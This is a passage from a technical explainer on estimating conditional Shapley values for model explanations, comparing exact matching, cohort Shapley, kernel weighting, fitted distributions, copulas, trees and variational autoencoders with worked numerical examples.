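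Exact matching works well when the features have few possible combinations. Frye and colleagues tried it on a public dataset about drug use, with ten yes/no features such as whether a person had taken ecstasy or mushrooms. They trained a random forest to predict whether the person had taken LSD. The model was right for 82% of new cases, in data where the more common answer accounts for 57%.

To estimate the conditional average, they picked a person from the test set and a random set of known features, then drew a random test-set row that matched the person on those features. They averaged the results over many such draws to get global Shapley values. For comparison, they trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and used each forest's accuracy as v(S). The two sets of Shapley values agreed, as they should if the original forest predicts about as well as its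 features allow.

Frye and colleagues also measured the mean squared difference between v(S) and the model's full output, which is smallest when v(S) is the true conditional average. It was 0.0436 with exact matching and 0.0634 with the marginal average. Both results are averages over many people, so errors in individual explanations could have cancelled out. They are therefore stronger evidence that the method describes what the forest relies on overall than that it explains one person's prediction.

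A second successful case does concern individuals. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) studied 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A commercial tool called COMPAS had rated each defendant's risk of reoffending. The tool is proprietary, so the researchers had its ratings but could not run it on new inputs, which ruled out the marginal average. They used five features: race, sex, age in three bands, prior convictions in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. These have 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 combinations, with an average of about 44 people in each, although some are much rarer than others.

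They coded a high rating as 1 and a low one as 0. The attribution to race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one, with averages of 0.067 and −0.101. COMPAS did not use race as an input, so these attributions come from the association between race and the features it did use. Researchers disagree about whether an unused feature should get credit for such an association. But with so many people per combination, a shortage of matches is unlikely to have produced these attributions.

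### How quickly the matches run out

Suppose we have 10,000 training rows, and all the features are yes/no, independent and evenly balanced. Each known feature halves the expected number of matching rows, so with k known features we expect 10,000 / 2^k matches. The chance that no row matches is (1 − 1/2^k)^10,000.

| Known features | Expected matching rows | Chance of no match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 313 | almost 0 |
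| 10 | 9.8 | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 99% |

Collecting more data helps very little. We would need about 105 million rows to expect 100 matches on all 20 features. Matches become rare even faster when features have more values. Ten features with five values each have nearly 9.8 million combinations, so we would expect 0.001 matches on all ten in 10,000 rows.

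Correlated features make matching rows more common for typical cases and rarer for unusual ones. If jobs and homes were independent in the loan data, each of the four combinations would have 2.5 rows on average. Instead, an applicant with a job and a home has four matching rows, while an applicant with a job but no home has one.

With continuous measurements, conditioning on a single known feature can leave almost no matching rows. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet. Very few people in a dataset will have exactly that height, and the person whose prediction is being explained may be the only one. They conclude that exact matching gives the right answer as the number of rows goes to infinity but is unreliable in practice. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) similarly call it the optimal procedure in theory and rule it out for practical use. Ruling it out is too sweeping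 for data like the COMPAS ratings but fair for most tables with many columns or precise measurements.

Large subsets, where matches are scarce, have as much influence on the Shapley value as small ones. A feature is equally likely to come in any of the d positions in a random order, so the subsets of each size from 0 to d − 1 have a total weight of 1/d. With 20 features, half of the weight falls on subsets of ten or more known features, for which the expected number of matches among our 10,000 rows is at most ten.

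### Noise, bias and empty sets

The estimate is noisy when few rows match. Its standard error is σ_S / √n_S, where σ_S is the standard deviation of the model's output among cases that match on S and n_S is the number of matching rows. The formula is the same for the marginal average, with the number of draws in place of n_S. For loan applicants with a job, the output is 0.9 four times in five and 0.3 otherwise, so σ_S = 0.24. With five matching rows, the standard error is 0.11, which is large next to attributions of 0.19 and 0.23. If we drew five new applicants with jobs from the same population, there would be a 33% chance (0.8^5) that all of them owned homes, and v({job}) would then come out at 0.9 instead of 0.78. We could reduce the marginal average's error by running the model on more spliced inputs, but we can raise n_S only by collecting more data.

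The spread σ_S usually shrinks as more features become known, because fewer are left to vary, but n_S shrinks much faster. For example, suppose a model adds up 20 independent, balanced yes/no features with equal weights. If σ is the standard deviation of its output over all cases, the standard error with no known features and 10,000 rows is 0.01σ. Knowing ten features halves the variance of the output but divides the number of matches by 1,024, so the standard error rises to about 0.23σ.

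A different error arises when x* is itself one of the training rows. It then matches itself on every subset, and the estimate moves towards f(x*). If m other rows match, the expected value of the estimate is

[f(x*) + m v(S)] / (m + 1) = v(S) + [f(x*) − v(S)] / (m + 1)

where v(S) is the true conditional average. With v({job}) = 0.78 and f(x*) = 0.9, nine other matches give an expected estimate of 0.792. One other match gives 0.84, and with no others the estimate is 0.9.

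This bias gives some features too much credit. Suppose a model has 20 independent, balanced yes/no inputs but uses only the first, returning 1 for yes and 0 for no, and we want to explain an output of 1. Since the features are independent, the true conditional average gives the first feature all the credit. But in a dataset of 10,000 rows that includes x*, matching on the other features often eliminates every row except x* before the first feature is added. The average is then already 1, so the features that eliminated those rows get the credit. Averaging m/(m + 1) over subsets of every size shows that the first feature gets only about 66% of the total in expectation, while the 19 unused features get about 1.8% each. With ten features instead of 20, the first feature gets 99%.

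We can remove the bias by leaving x* out of the rows being averaged, but then some subsets may have no matches. The same can happen when x* is a new case. For those subsets, the formula for v̂(S) divides zero by zero, so the estimate is undefined and cannot be used in the Shapley formula.

The shapr package handles these gaps by adding any explained input whose combination of values is missing from the training data and giving it a count of 0.001 (Redelmeier and Olsen, 2025, *R/approach_categorical.R*). According to a comment in the code, the proper count would be zero, but zero causes an error later in the computation. The small count makes almost no difference when training rows match. When none do, and no other added input matches either, x* gets all of the weight and v(S) becomes f(x*). The user gets a number that looks like any other estimate, although no training row contributed to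 it. Users who know from another source how common the combinations are can avoid this by supplying their own table of probabilities.

### When every value is unique

In the extreme case, exact matching gives the same explanation for every model. Suppose x* is in the training data and no other row shares any of its values. As Sundararajan and Najmi show, all d features then get the same attribution:

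φ_i = [f(x*) − v(∅)] / d

To prove this, let S be any non-empty set of features. A matching row must share at least one value with x*, and only x* itself does, so v(S) = f(x*). If the features are added one at a time, in any order, the first moves the value from v(∅) to f(x*) and gets the whole difference as credit. The others leave the value unchanged and get no credit. Each feature comes first in 1/d of the orders, so its average credit is 1/d of the difference. The proof depends only on f's output on x* and its average output, so it holds even if the model uses only one of the features.

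A single unique value is enough to distort an explanation. Suppose the input being explained is one of the four applicants in the loan data who have both a job and a home. We add a third column for exact income, which the model does not use, and no other applicant shares this applicant's income.

| Known features | Matching rows | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.48 |
| Job | 5 | 0.78 |
| Home | 5 | 0.82 |
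| Job and home | 4 | 0.90 |
| Income, with or without the others | 1 | 0.90 |

With three features, the Shapley weights are ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each set of one feature and ⅓ for the set of two. The attribution to income is

φ_income = ⅓(0.90 − 0.48) + ⅙(0.90 − 0.78) + ⅙(0.90 − 0.82) + ⅓(0.90 − 0.90) = 0.173

For the other two features, every term in which income is already known is zero. That leaves

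φ_home = ⅓(0.82 − 0.48) + ⅙(0.90 − 0.78) = 0.133

φ_job = ⅓(0.78 − 0.48) + ⅙(0.90 − 0.82) = 0.113

Income ranks as the most important feature, although changing it would never change the model's output. Under the marginal average, income would get zero, and the job and the home would keep their values of 0.16 and 0.26.

The conditional average might justify giving income some credit if people with higher incomes were more likely to have jobs and homes. But exact matching can't detect such a relationship from one row. It would give the income column the same 0.173 if it contained random numbers or account numbers instead.

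The attributions therefore depend on which columns we count as features. Without the income column, the job and the home get 0.19 and 0.23 again. Sundararajan and Najmi found a related effect in models that average several decision trees. On the medical data described below, even with two small trees, they found large differences between the whole model's attributions and the average of its trees' attributions, which one would expect to be equal. In the example they use to explain this, they treat each part of the model as a function of only the features it uses. If every tree gets the same full list of features, the model's attributions do equal the average of the trees' attributions, because the model's mean output over a fixed set of matching rows is the mean of the trees' mean outputs.

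The medical data cover 442 diabetes patients, with ten features: age, sex, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and six blood measurements. The outcome measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The model kept only BMI, blood pressure and one blood measurement, and it explained 35% of the variance.

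They then explained the predictions for 20 patients by exact matching, which gave the seven unused features non-zero attributions. BMI's attributions varied more from patient to patient than those for sex. Sex has only two values in the data, so knowing it leaves many matching rows, while knowing a precise blood measurement may leave only a few.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data would remove even these differences. With the noise added, no two patients share a value, so the equal-attribution result applies. If the model's prediction for a patient is 50 points above the average, each of the ten features gets 5 points, so the seven unused features together get 35. BMI and sex get the same attribution, although BMI has the largest coefficient in the model and sex has none. The noise can be far too small to matter medically or to change the predictions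 noticeably. Recording a measurement to one more decimal place could have a similar effect.

### Checking the matches

The simplest check is to count the matching rows for each subset, which the algorithm has to find anyway. Mase and colleagues warn that some averages may use very few people and be "potentially poorly determined", though they still prefer these to outputs for impossible inputs. The standard error helps show how many matches are enough. With a hundred matches, it is a tenth of the standard deviation of the outputs, and with ten it is about a third. It helps to look at the counts separately for each subset size, since every size has the same total weight.

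Users can first count how many rows share x*'s value in each column. A value that occurs only once will cause the same problem as the exact income did. Names, account numbers, dates and precise amounts are likely to do this. Grouping such values into bands, as Mase and colleagues did with age and prior convictions, restores some matches, but the attributions then depend on the bands.

If x* is in the training data, one can also repeat the calculation without it. For any S where v(S) changes a lot or becomes undefined, the original estimate depended mainly on the prediction it was supposed to explain. One can also add a column of random values, with about as many different values as a typical feature. The column's true conditional attribution is zero, so any attribution it receives is error. In the example with 20 yes/no features, the column would typically receive close to 2% of the total.

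Resampling is less reliable as a warning. To judge the uncertainty of their COMPAS results, Mase and colleagues used the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every row a random weight and recomputes the attributions, and they repeated this 1,000 times. No row's weight is ever zero, so the explained person always has at least one match. The spread of the results is informative when several rows match. But when x* is the only match, v(S) equals f(x*) whatever the weights are. If all the values are unique, the attributions vary between repetitions only because v(∅) does, and the intervals can be narrow even though the attributions contain no information about which features the model uses.

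## Weighting training rows by how closely they match

When too few training rows match x* exactly, the simplest fix is to accept near matches. We choose a tolerance for each known feature, keep the rows whose values are within that tolerance of x*'s values, and average the model's outputs on those rows. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on their diabetes data with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The attributions changed with the tolerance, and it was unclear to them how much smoothing to do.

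Neither tolerance leaves many rows when several features must match. If a feature has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and x* is at its average, about 8% of rows lie within 0.1 standard deviations and 16% within 0.2. Among 442 patients, that is about 35 or 70 rows. Matching on a second, independent feature leaves about 3 or 11, and matching on a third leaves fewer than two with either tolerance.

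### Groups of similar rows

Cohort Shapley allows a different tolerance for each feature. A row is similar to x* on feature j if their values differ by no more than δ_j. A subject expert has to choose δ_j, and setting it to zero requires an exact match. The tolerance can also be a percentage of x*'s value, so that a gap of $5,000 matters more for a small income than for a large one. The rows that are similar on every known feature form a cohort, and v(S) is the average prediction over that cohort.

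This works for tables that mix categories and measurements. For 1,045 passengers of the Titanic, Mase and colleagues required exact matches on sex, ticket class and the numbers of relatives aboard, and allowed a difference of up to a tenth of the range for age and fare. That is a loose limit for fares because the highest was about £512. A passenger who paid £8 counts as similar to anyone who paid less than about £59, which includes most of the passengers. For house prices in Boston, they used a tenth of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which a few extreme values can't widen.

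For one neighbourhood in the Boston data, attributions computed against an average baseline ranked the crime rate first, while cohort Shapley ranked it near the bottom. Mase and colleagues trace the high attribution to a spliced input far from any real neighbourhood, where they don't trust the model's prediction.

A tolerance also changes what the attributions add up to. Even when all the features are known, the cohort may contain rows other than x*, so v(S) is the cohort's average instead of f(x*). If the tolerances were so wide that all rows counted as similar, every v(S) in the loan data would be 0.48 and every attribution would be zero.

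### Weights that fall with distance

With a tolerance, a row just inside the limit counts as much as a perfect match and a row just outside counts for nothing. Aas and colleagues replace the limit with weights that shrink gradually. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute each training row's distance from x* on the known features:

   D_S(x*, x^i) = √[ (x*_S − x^i_S)ᵀ C_S⁻¹ (x*_S − x^i_S) / |S| ]

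2. Turn the distance into a weight:

   w_i = exp(−D_S(x*, x^i)² / 2σ²)

3. Sort the rows by weight and keep the K heaviest, where K is just large enough for them to hold more than 90% of the total weight.

4. Splice the known values of x* into each of these rows, run the model, and take the weighted average:

   v̂(S) = Σ_k w_k f(x*_S, x^k_rest) / Σ_k w_k

In the first step, C_S is the covariance matrix of the known features, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. The distance is a scaled version of the Mahalanobis distance. With one known feature, it is the difference between the two rows' values, measured in standard deviations. With several uncorrelated features, it is the root mean square of those differences.

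Correlation between features changes which rows count as near. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. Someone one standard deviation taller and one standard deviation heavier than the person in x* is at a distance of 0.73, but someone taller and lighter by the same amounts is at 3.16, because that combination is much less common.

The number σ, called the bandwidth, sets how fast the weights fall. With σ = 0.1, four training rows might look like this:

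| Distance from x* | Weight | Share of total weight | Output after splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 80.5% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 18.0% | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.000004 | almost 0 | 0.2 |

The first two rows hold 98.5% of the weight, so we drop the others, and the estimate is (0.61 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.6) / (0.61 + 0.14) = 0.76. Keeping all four rows would also give 0.76. The cut-off avoids running the model on rows that would hardly affect the result. Jullum and colleagues describe a cut-off of 95% in the current version of the shapr package, where users can also cap the number of rows.

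The distance can only be computed from numbers, so Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, describe the method as limited to continuous features. Giving each category its own 0/1 column can get around this, but a feature with hundreds of categories then becomes hundreds of columns. For the loan data, a single 0/1 column per feature is enough. The job column has a standard deviation of 0.5, so "yes" and "no" are 2 standard deviations apart. At σ = 0.1, an applicant without a job has a weight of e^−200, which is practically zero, so v({job}) is 0.78, the same as with exact matching.

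### Effective sample size

Rows with tiny weights add almost nothing to the estimate, so the number of rows overstates how much data it rests on. The effective sample size corrects for this:

n_eff = (Σ_k w_k)² / Σ_k w_k²

n_eff is K if K rows have equal weights, and 1 if one row has all the weight. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average, which is s² Σ w_k² / (Σ w_k)² = s²/n_eff if the outputs are independent and each has variance s². The standard error is therefore s/√n_eff, the same as for an unweighted average of n_eff rows. The four rows in the table have an effective sample size of about 1.5.

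Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) show in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* that averages of this type are a form of importance sampling, which draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to approximate another. The effective sample size is a common check in importance sampling too.

The effective sample size falls quickly as known features are added. For 2,000 training rows, normally distributed features, σ = 0.1 and an x* that is average on every known feature, it is about 280 with one known feature, 78 with two, 28 with three and below ten with five. Correlation between the features doesn't change these figures, because the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for it. The effective sample size is smaller when x* is unusual. If x* is one standard deviation above average on each of three independent known features, it is already below ten.

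Dividing the distance by |S| makes the number of effective rows fall more slowly as known features are added. Without the division, the distance would grow with every added feature, and three known features would leave fewer than ten effective rows instead of 28. But the division also lets a row differ more from x* on any one feature and still get a substantial weight.

The method returns a number even when no row is close. Only the ratios between weights matter, so if the nearest row is at a distance of 1 and the next at 1.1, the nearest gets more than 99.99% of their combined weight. The estimate then comes almost entirely from one row that isn't much like x*, and we have to compute n_eff to detect this. If x* is in the training data, its distance is zero, and it can dominate the average as it does in exact matching.

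### Choosing the bandwidth

A small σ relies on a few close rows, so the estimate has little bias but a lot of noise. A large σ uses more rows, which reduces the noise, but many of them are poor matches. We can see both effects in a case with two normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The model simply returns the second feature. We know that the first is 2, so the true conditional average is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With a large training set, the kernel estimate is centred on 1.6 / (1 + σ²), because rows nearer the average are more common and pull the estimate towards it. With 2,000 rows:

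| Bandwidth σ | Centre of the estimates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.60 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 289 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 889 |
| Very large | 0 | 2,000 |

At σ = 0.1 the bias is 0.02 and the standard error is about 0.1, so most of the error is noise. At σ = 0.5 the bias is 0.32 and the standard error is only about 0.04.

The last row is the marginal average. As σ grows, all the weights approach 1, and the method becomes a plain average over spliced inputs, as in Kernel SHAP. In the loan data, v({job}) falls from 0.78 at σ = 0.1 to 0.74 at σ = 1, and approaches 0.60 as σ increases further. If the known and missing features are independent, the estimate is unbiased at any σ, and a large σ is better. The more strongly they depend on each other, the smaller σ has to be.

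Aas and colleagues choose σ with the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which rewards a close fit and penalizes flexibility. For a given x* and S, they treat the spliced outputs as values to predict from the known features. Let r be the average squared difference between each row's spliced output and the kernel's weighted average around that row. Let h be the sum, over all n rows, of the share of the weight that each row has in its own average. The best σ minimizes

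AICc = log r + (1 + h/n) / (1 − (h + 2)/n)

(The original's last division is by 2, apparently a misprint for n.) When σ is tiny, each row's prediction depends mostly on its own output, so r is close to zero, but h approaches n and the second term becomes very large. When σ is huge, h is 1 and the second term is small, but r is large if the known features help predict the output.

This search has to run for every subset and every explained input. To save time, Aas and colleagues also tried one σ for all subsets of the same size, and a fixed σ of 0.1 for all subsets and inputs. In tests with three features, the shared σ did about as well as the full search. Using the fixed value is much faster and is the default in shapr, according to the package's help page *setup_approach*. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2026) note in *Package {shapr}* that the package's Python version doesn't offer AICc.

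Another check, which takes less computation, is to recompute the attributions at several bandwidths. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting them over a range of σ for their own method, Neighbourhood SHAP, because only the weights change and the model doesn't have to run again. We don't have to rerun it here either if we keep the outputs for all the rows. Neighbourhood SHAP, however, gives more weight to rows that resemble x* on the missing features, so it compares x* with its neighbours instead of estimating the conditional average.

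### Splicing near matches or averaging their own predictions

Cohort Shapley averages the predictions for the similar rows without changing the rows, while Aas and colleagues first replace the rows' known feature values with those of x*. The results are identical when the rows match x* exactly on those features, because the replacement changes nothing, but they can differ greatly when the match is only approximate.

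Suppose a model approves loans for incomes of at least $50,000, and we know that an applicant earns $50,500. A similar applicant in the training data earns $49,500, so the model rejects them. Averaging the rows' own predictions counts that rejection, even though the first applicant's income is known to be above the limit. Splicing changes the income in the training row to $50,500, and the model correctly approves the loan. Splicing also ensures that v(S) equals f(x*) when all the features are known.

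But splicing can still create impossible inputs. Mase and colleagues mention hospital records that list a patient's minimum and average blood oxygen. If x* has a minimum of 94.0 and a near match has a minimum of 93.8 and an average of 93.9, the spliced patient's average is below their minimum. These errors are usually smaller than in the marginal average, because the known values change only slightly. Averaging the rows' own predictions avoids them.

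The methods also fail differently when the matching is too loose. On the loan data at σ = 1, splicing gives 0.74 for v({job}) and the rows' own predictions give 0.71. As σ grows, splicing approaches the marginal average of 0.60, while the rows' own predictions approach 0.48, the average over all applicants, which ignores the known job. Splicing is therefore better when the model responds sharply to the known features and the matches are loose. The rows' own predictions are preferable when impossible combinations are a serious concern or only stored predictions are available.

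### Tests with three and ten features

Aas and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, for which they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. Each experiment had ten batches. In each batch, they generated 2,000 new training rows, fitted a model and explained its predictions for 100 new test cases (1,000 in total). They measured the average absolute error of the attributions and allowed every method at most 1,000 training rows or draws per subset.

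The experiments with three features used three types of data: normally distributed features with correlations from 0 to 0.98, skewed features with many extreme values, and features that form two separate clusters. The outcome was either the sum of the features or a sum of step functions, plus a little noise. The model was a linear regression for the sum of the features and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for the sum of step functions.

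For the linear model with normal features, the marginal method worked well when the features were independent, but every other method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The practical difference at 0.05 is small because the marginal and conditional averages are still nearly equal. The kernel method was the most accurate on the clustered data. With normal features, a method that fits a normal distribution to the data did best, as expected. Choosing σ by AICc worked better than fixing it at 0.1 for the linear model with normal features, but worse when the features were skewed.

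These errors are measured against the conditional attributions, so they aren't evidence that the marginal attributions are wrong for someone who wants the marginal average. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) used the same kernel method to explain a linear model with three features from smartphone motion data, but took the marginal attributions as correct, so the kernel method's departures from the marginal average count as errors there.

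The ten-feature experiments used normal features with both types of outcome, and skewed features with the step functions. One of the ten features had no effect on the outcome. The results for the skewed features, where the combined methods use the kernel for up to three known features and a fitted distribution for larger subsets, were:

| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Marginal average (Kernel SHAP) | 1.182 |
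| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Kernel, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Kernel combined with copula | 0.236 |
| Kernel combined with normal distribution | 0.199 |

The copula is a more flexible version of the normal distribution. The kernel alone had about a quarter of the marginal method's error. Combining it with the normal distribution cut the error by another third, even though the normal distribution alone did worse than the kernel.

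Aas and colleagues then applied the best combination to a real model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The attributions were close to the marginal ones for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different for two others with strong dependence. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under the marginal average. Nobody knows the true conditional attributions for this model, so the evidence for the combined method comes from the simulations.

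Aas and colleagues chose the limit of three known features by trial and error. They suggest cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data, as a more systematic way. In their experiments, the kernel worked very well for small subsets, but the normal distribution and the copula did better for larger ones. This fits the fall in effective sample size with 2,000 rows. The limit also agrees with earlier research, in which very few methods try to estimate a distribution given more than three known features without first reducing their number. Of the 1,022 subsets of ten features that are neither empty nor complete, 175 contain three features or fewer, so the combined method uses the fitted distribution for the other 847.

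## Sampling the missing features from a fitted distribution

For more than three known features, the most accurate method in Aas and colleagues' test on skewed data stopped looking for similar rows. It drew the missing values from a fitted distribution instead. Methods of this type have two steps:

1. Fit a model of how the features vary together. This uses the features of every training row but not the predictive model f.
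2. For each set S, draw K sets of missing values from the fitted distribution given the known values of x*. Run f on each completed input and average the outputs.

This method averages predictions as the marginal average does, but it draws the missing values from the fitted distribution. Because the fit covers every combination of known values, the method doesn't need matching rows in the data. For example, a relation between height and weight fitted to people of ordinary height also gives a range of weights for someone taller than anyone in the data. That range is right only if the relation still holds at that height.

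### The normal distribution

Aas and colleagues' simplest version assumes that the features jointly follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The features' means μ and covariance matrix Σ describe such a distribution completely. For ten features that makes 65 numbers (ten means, ten variances and 45 covariances), and we can calculate all of them directly from the training rows. The missing features, given the known ones, then also have a normal distribution, with

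mean = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x*_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_rest,rest − Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ Σ_S,rest

Here Σ_S,S holds the covariances among the known features, Σ_rest,rest those among the missing ones, and Σ_rest,S and Σ_S,rest those between the two groups. The first formula starts from the missing features' overall means and shifts them according to how far the known features are from their own means. The second starts from the missing features' covariances and subtracts the part that the known features account for.

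Take the two features from the bandwidth example, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The first feature is 2. For the second,

mean = 0 + 0.8 × (2 − 0) = 1.6

variance = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

so we draw it from a normal distribution with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6. If the model simply returns the second feature, v(S) is 1.6. If it returns 1 when the second feature is above 2 and 0 otherwise, v(S) is the chance of a draw above 2, which is 25%. The marginal average would be 2%. Running this model once, on the mean of 1.6, would return 0, which is why we need many draws and can't just use the best guess. A single run is enough only if f is linear in the missing features.

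The fit is precise because it uses every row. With 2,000 training rows, the estimate of 1.6 has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with about 0.1 for the kernel method at σ = 0.1. The advantage grows with the number of known features. If nine features are known and the model returns the tenth, the standard error is typically 7% of the tenth feature's standard deviation given the other nine. With only five known features, the kernel method already has fewer than ten effective rows, so its standard error is more than 30% of the corresponding standard deviation.

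These figures hold only if the features are normal, which means that every relation is a straight line, the spread around the line is the same everywhere, and each feature has a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose the first feature is standard normal and the second is its square. They are uncorrelated, so the second is drawn from a normal distribution with its overall mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1.4, whatever the value of the first. When the first feature is 2, the second must be 4, but the estimate for a model that returns the second feature is 1. About a quarter of the draws are negative, which is impossible for a square.

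Features whose values fall in separate clusters cause a different error. If a missing feature is close to −1 half the time and close to 1 the other half, a fitted normal distribution puts 38% of the draws between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no real cases. Aas and colleagues' kernel method also beat the fitted distributions on clustered data.

The formulas also fit categorical features badly. In the loan data, coding "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 gives a correlation of 0.6 between having a job and owning a home. For an applicant with a job, home ownership then has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The mean is right, since four in five of these applicants own a home, but the draws are values such as 0.5 or 1.3 instead of 0 or 1. If the model treats anything above 0.5 as a "yes", v({job}) is 0.76 instead of 0.78. Unordered categories such as occupation need a numerical code first.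 Aas and colleagues think the most promising code for this purpose is entity embedding, in which a neural network learns a set of numbers for each category.

Olsen and colleagues added two other families of distributions to their 2023 comparison. The generalized hyperbolic distribution allows skewed features and many extreme values, and the Burr distribution describes strictly positive features. Both have usable conditional formulas, but their parameters are harder to estimate. The choice of family affects accuracy. In a simulation from *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, methods that assume normal or nearly normal features did best when the features were normal, but became notably less accurate when they followed a Burr distribution.

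### Copulas

The Gaussian copula lets each feature keep its own distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the relations between features. A copula is a joint distribution in which every variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution F can be written as

F(x_1, …, x_d) = C(F_1(x_1), …, F_d(x_d))

where F_j(x_j) is the share of cases with a value of at most x_j on feature j, and C is a copula. Aas and colleagues take each F_j from the training data and assume that C has the form it would have for normal features.

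Suppose we know an applicant's income, which is higher than 97.7% of the incomes in the training data, and want to draw their savings:

1. Convert every training value to its percentile, and the percentile to the matching point on a standard normal curve, called its normal score. The 50th percentile becomes 0, and the applicant's income becomes 2.
2. Calculate the correlations between the scores and apply the normal formulas to them. If the correlation is 0.8, the savings score has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6.
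3. Draw savings scores and convert them back. A score of 1.6 is the 94.5th percentile, so it becomes the amount at the 94.5th percentile of savings in the training data. A score of 1 becomes the amount at the 84th percentile.

The generated savings always lie within the range of the training data, and if a feature's distribution has two peaks, the generated values have them too. But the copula doesn't help in the example of a number and its square. Their normal scores are also uncorrelated, so the copula draws the square from its overall distribution, and the estimate is still 1 instead of 4.

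A Gaussian copula also makes it unlikely that two features are extreme together. With a correlation of 0.8, an applicant at the 99th percentile of income has a 22% chance of being at or above the 99th percentile of savings. At the 99.99th percentile of income, the chance that savings are at least as extreme is only 11%, and it approaches zero further out. If the largest incomes and savings do go together, the savings drawn for applicants with very high incomes will be too low. The copula is more flexible than a plain normal distribution, but it did worse in Aas and colleagues' ten-feature test on skewed data.

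Vine copulas allow a different kind of relation for each pair of features. For three features, one copula links the first and second, another links the second and third, and another links the first and third given the second. Ten features need 45 of these pair copulas. Aas, Nagler and colleagues used vine copulas for Shapley values in 2021, with pair copulas whose shape is estimated from the data instead of set by a fixed formula. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021) say in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* that this makes the explanations more precise but takes more computation.

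### Trees and forests

Conditional inference trees assume no particular formula for the distribution, and they accept numbers and categories together. Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, grow a separate tree for each set S, which predicts all the missing features at once from the known ones:

1. Test whether the missing features are independent of each known feature. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a relation at least this strong by chance if there were none.
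2. Combine the p-values into one overall test. If its p-value is above a chosen level α, stop. Otherwise, split the rows into two groups on the known feature with the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this within each group until no group splits any further. The final groups are the leaves.
4. Find the leaf that x* falls into, draw rows from it with replacement, and splice their missing values into x*.

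The rows in a leaf are approximate matches, as in the tolerance methods, but the tests determine which known features have to match and how closely. If the tests find no dependence, the tree doesn't split, every row is equally likely to be drawn, and the result is the marginal average. Redelmeier and colleagues consider this ability to adapt a major advantage.

It also means that the method can return the marginal average because there are too few rows to detect a relation. In the loan data, an exact test of whether home ownership depends on having a job gives a p-value of 0.21. At the conventional α = 0.05, the tree doesn't split and v({job}) is 0.60. At α = 0.5, it splits (if we let it divide so few rows) and v({job}) is 0.78. Redelmeier and colleagues give their α as 0.5, but report that the trees never split with three or four independent features. At α = 0.5, a large share of the trees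 would have split by chance, so 0.5 is probably a misprint for 0.05. With five or more independent features, some trees did split by chance, which made the method slightly less accurate than the marginal average.

Wide leaves bias the estimate the same way a large tolerance does. In the example with two normal features, if the leaf contains every row with a first feature above 1, the estimate is 1.22 instead of 1.6, because the first feature in most of those rows is closer to 1 than to 2. Drawing 1,000 times from a leaf with 20 rows adds no information beyond those 20 rows. Olsen and colleagues' 2023 comparison therefore runs f once for each distinct row and weights the output by how often the row was drawn.

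The trees don't need a separate 0/1 column for each category, which saves a lot of computation. With such columns, five features with six categories each would become 25 columns, which have 33.6 million subsets instead of 32. Redelmeier and colleagues ran the methods that need these columns only on data with three or four features. But growing a new tree for every subset also takes a lot of computation.

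Adversarial random forests, which David Watson and colleagues introduced in 2023, need to be fitted only once for all subsets of features. We first shuffle each column of the data separately, which produces fake rows with no relations between features, and train a random forest to distinguish the real rows from the fake ones. To do this, the forest has to split the data where the features are related. We then make new fake rows by shuffling each column only within the forest's leaves, train another forest, and repeat until the forest does no better than guessing. The features are then roughly independent within each leaf, so a separate distribution for each feature describes the leaf well enough.

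To generate missing values for x*, we choose a leaf at random, favouring leaves that hold more of the data and in which the known values are more probable. We then draw each missing feature separately from its distribution in that leaf. The method handles both numerical and categorical features. With few training rows, the leaves have to be wide, and the draws lose any relations between features that remain within a leaf.

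### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers, called latent variables and written z, and then reconstructs the row from them. A variational autoencoder works with probability distributions at both stages, so it can also generate new rows. Ivanov and colleagues' variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning, or VAEAC (2019), can fill in any set of missing features given any set of known ones. Olsen and colleagues applied it to Shapley values in their 2021 paper. It has three parts:

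- The full encoder, q, sees the whole row and returns a distribution for z.
- The masked encoder, r, sees only the known features and returns its own distribution for z.
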